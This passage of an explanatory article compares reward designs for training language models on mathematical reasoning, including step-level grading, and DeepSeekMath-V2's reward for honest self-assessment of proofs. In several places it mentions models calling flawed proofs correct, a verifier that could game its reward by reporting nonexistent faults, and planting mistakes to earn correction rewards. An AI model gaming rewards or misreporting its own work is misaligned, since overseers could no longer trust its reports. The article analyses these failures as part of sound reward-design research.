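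If the answer is wrong, a language model compares the reasoning with the written solution. Reasoning that the solution uses gets the usual negative outcome reward, and everything else gets 0. An abandoned attempt therefore gets no penalty, even if it contained errors.

If the answer is right, the grader locates the point where the model detected a mistake, traces the mistake back to its source and judges the steps in between. It always counts the reflection as correct. Correct stretches get the normalized outcome reward, and wrong ones get that reward minus α times the group's accuracy. The grader merges neighboring steps with the same judgment, so splitting a correct step into several doesn't increase the reward.

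Suppose α is 1 and half the group's solutions are right, so right solutions have a normalized reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. In the trace that ends in 23, the recovered mistake (steps 3 and 4) gets +0.5 and the other steps get +1, so training still makes the mistake more likely. If three quarters of the group's solutions were right, the correct steps would get about +0.58 and the recovered mistake −0.17. With α = 1, the recovered mistake gets a negative reward once the model solves the problem more than about 68% of the time.

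The trace that ends in 22 shows a weakness of the rule. Its written solution would probably use the counts of 16 and 10, the least common multiple of 30 and the wrong count of 4. Steps 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 would therefore each get −1, though only the last two are wrong. The false claim about 60 doesn't appear in the solution, so it would get 0. The rule would then penalize the model for correcting that mistake but not for making it. The paper accepts that its rule penalizes some correct steps in exchange for not needing a grader that can solve the problem.

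After training on 700 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 32.7% for one trained with GRPO on 4,250 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% after 1,070 problems, compared with 58.7% for GRPO after about 2,000. These figures exaggerate the reduction in training data because they exclude solutions that were filtered out for receiving no process reward. The filtering may also explain some of the gain. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter grader with a 4-billion-parameter one barely changed the results, which supports the claim that the grader doesn't need to be much stronger than the model it grades.

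DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't grade the exploratory reasoning at all. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and then assessed it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore reward both the proof and an honest assessment of it:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − actual score|) × quality of the assessment.

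If the output is in the right format and an honest assessment has a quality of 1, the possible rewards include these:

| Written proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The best strategy is to find and fix mistakes before writing the final proof. Mistakes in the earlier reasoning don't lower the reward, and fixing them doesn't by itself raise it, so planting mistakes to fix would not increase it. Admitting to a bad proof earns a reward of 0.24, but an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average.

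This moves the difficulty to the verifier. A verifier trained only to predict experts' scores could receive full reward while reporting nonexistent faults. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Using this model's feedback in training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its score predictions stayed equally accurate.

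### Which steps gain and which lose

The designs differ widely in how they treat the false claim in step 3 and the correction in step 5 across both versions of the divisibility trace. For the progress, reflection and preference rewards, the table shows only the added reward, without any outcome reward. The reflection row assumes that the trace scores above the group's average.

| Reward | False claim, answer 23 | Correction, answer 23 | False claim, answer 22 | Correction, answer 22 |
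|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Gains | Gains | Loses | Loses |
| Protected opening | Gains | Gains | Loses | Loses |
| Progress under a prover | Loses | Gains | Loses | Gains |
| Progress to an immediate answer | Loses | Gains | Loses | Loses slightly |
| Reflection score for the trace | Gains | Gains | Gains | Gains |
| Preference for the fixed step | Loses | Gains | Loses | Gains |
| *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* | Gains less | Gains | No effect | Loses |
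| Finished proof and self-assessment | Gains | Gains | Loses | Loses |

Only progress under a prover and preferences for fixed steps discourage the mistake and encourage the correction in both traces. Both reward the correction based on what comes before it, whether or not the model makes a mistake later. But the progress scores depend on the prover's ability, and the preference method needs examples in which someone has already identified the mistake and its correction.

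### Small experiments and one large one

Except for DeepSeekMath-V2, the training results for these designs come from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Many of the differences are only one or two points, and larger models may correct themselves often enough to need less help. In the step-level preference experiments, gains were smaller for newer models, which the researchers attribute partly to those models correcting themselves more before this training.

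DeepSeekMath-V2 is built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, a far larger model. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its score on the 2024 Putnam beat the best human result of 90. For these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The results show that grading finished proofs can work at scale, but because the search also used a great deal of computation, they don't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

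The 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 describe rewards for final answers in mathematics, but neither describes a separate reward for correcting a mistake. Developers don't publish every detail of their training, so some may use such rewards without reporting them.
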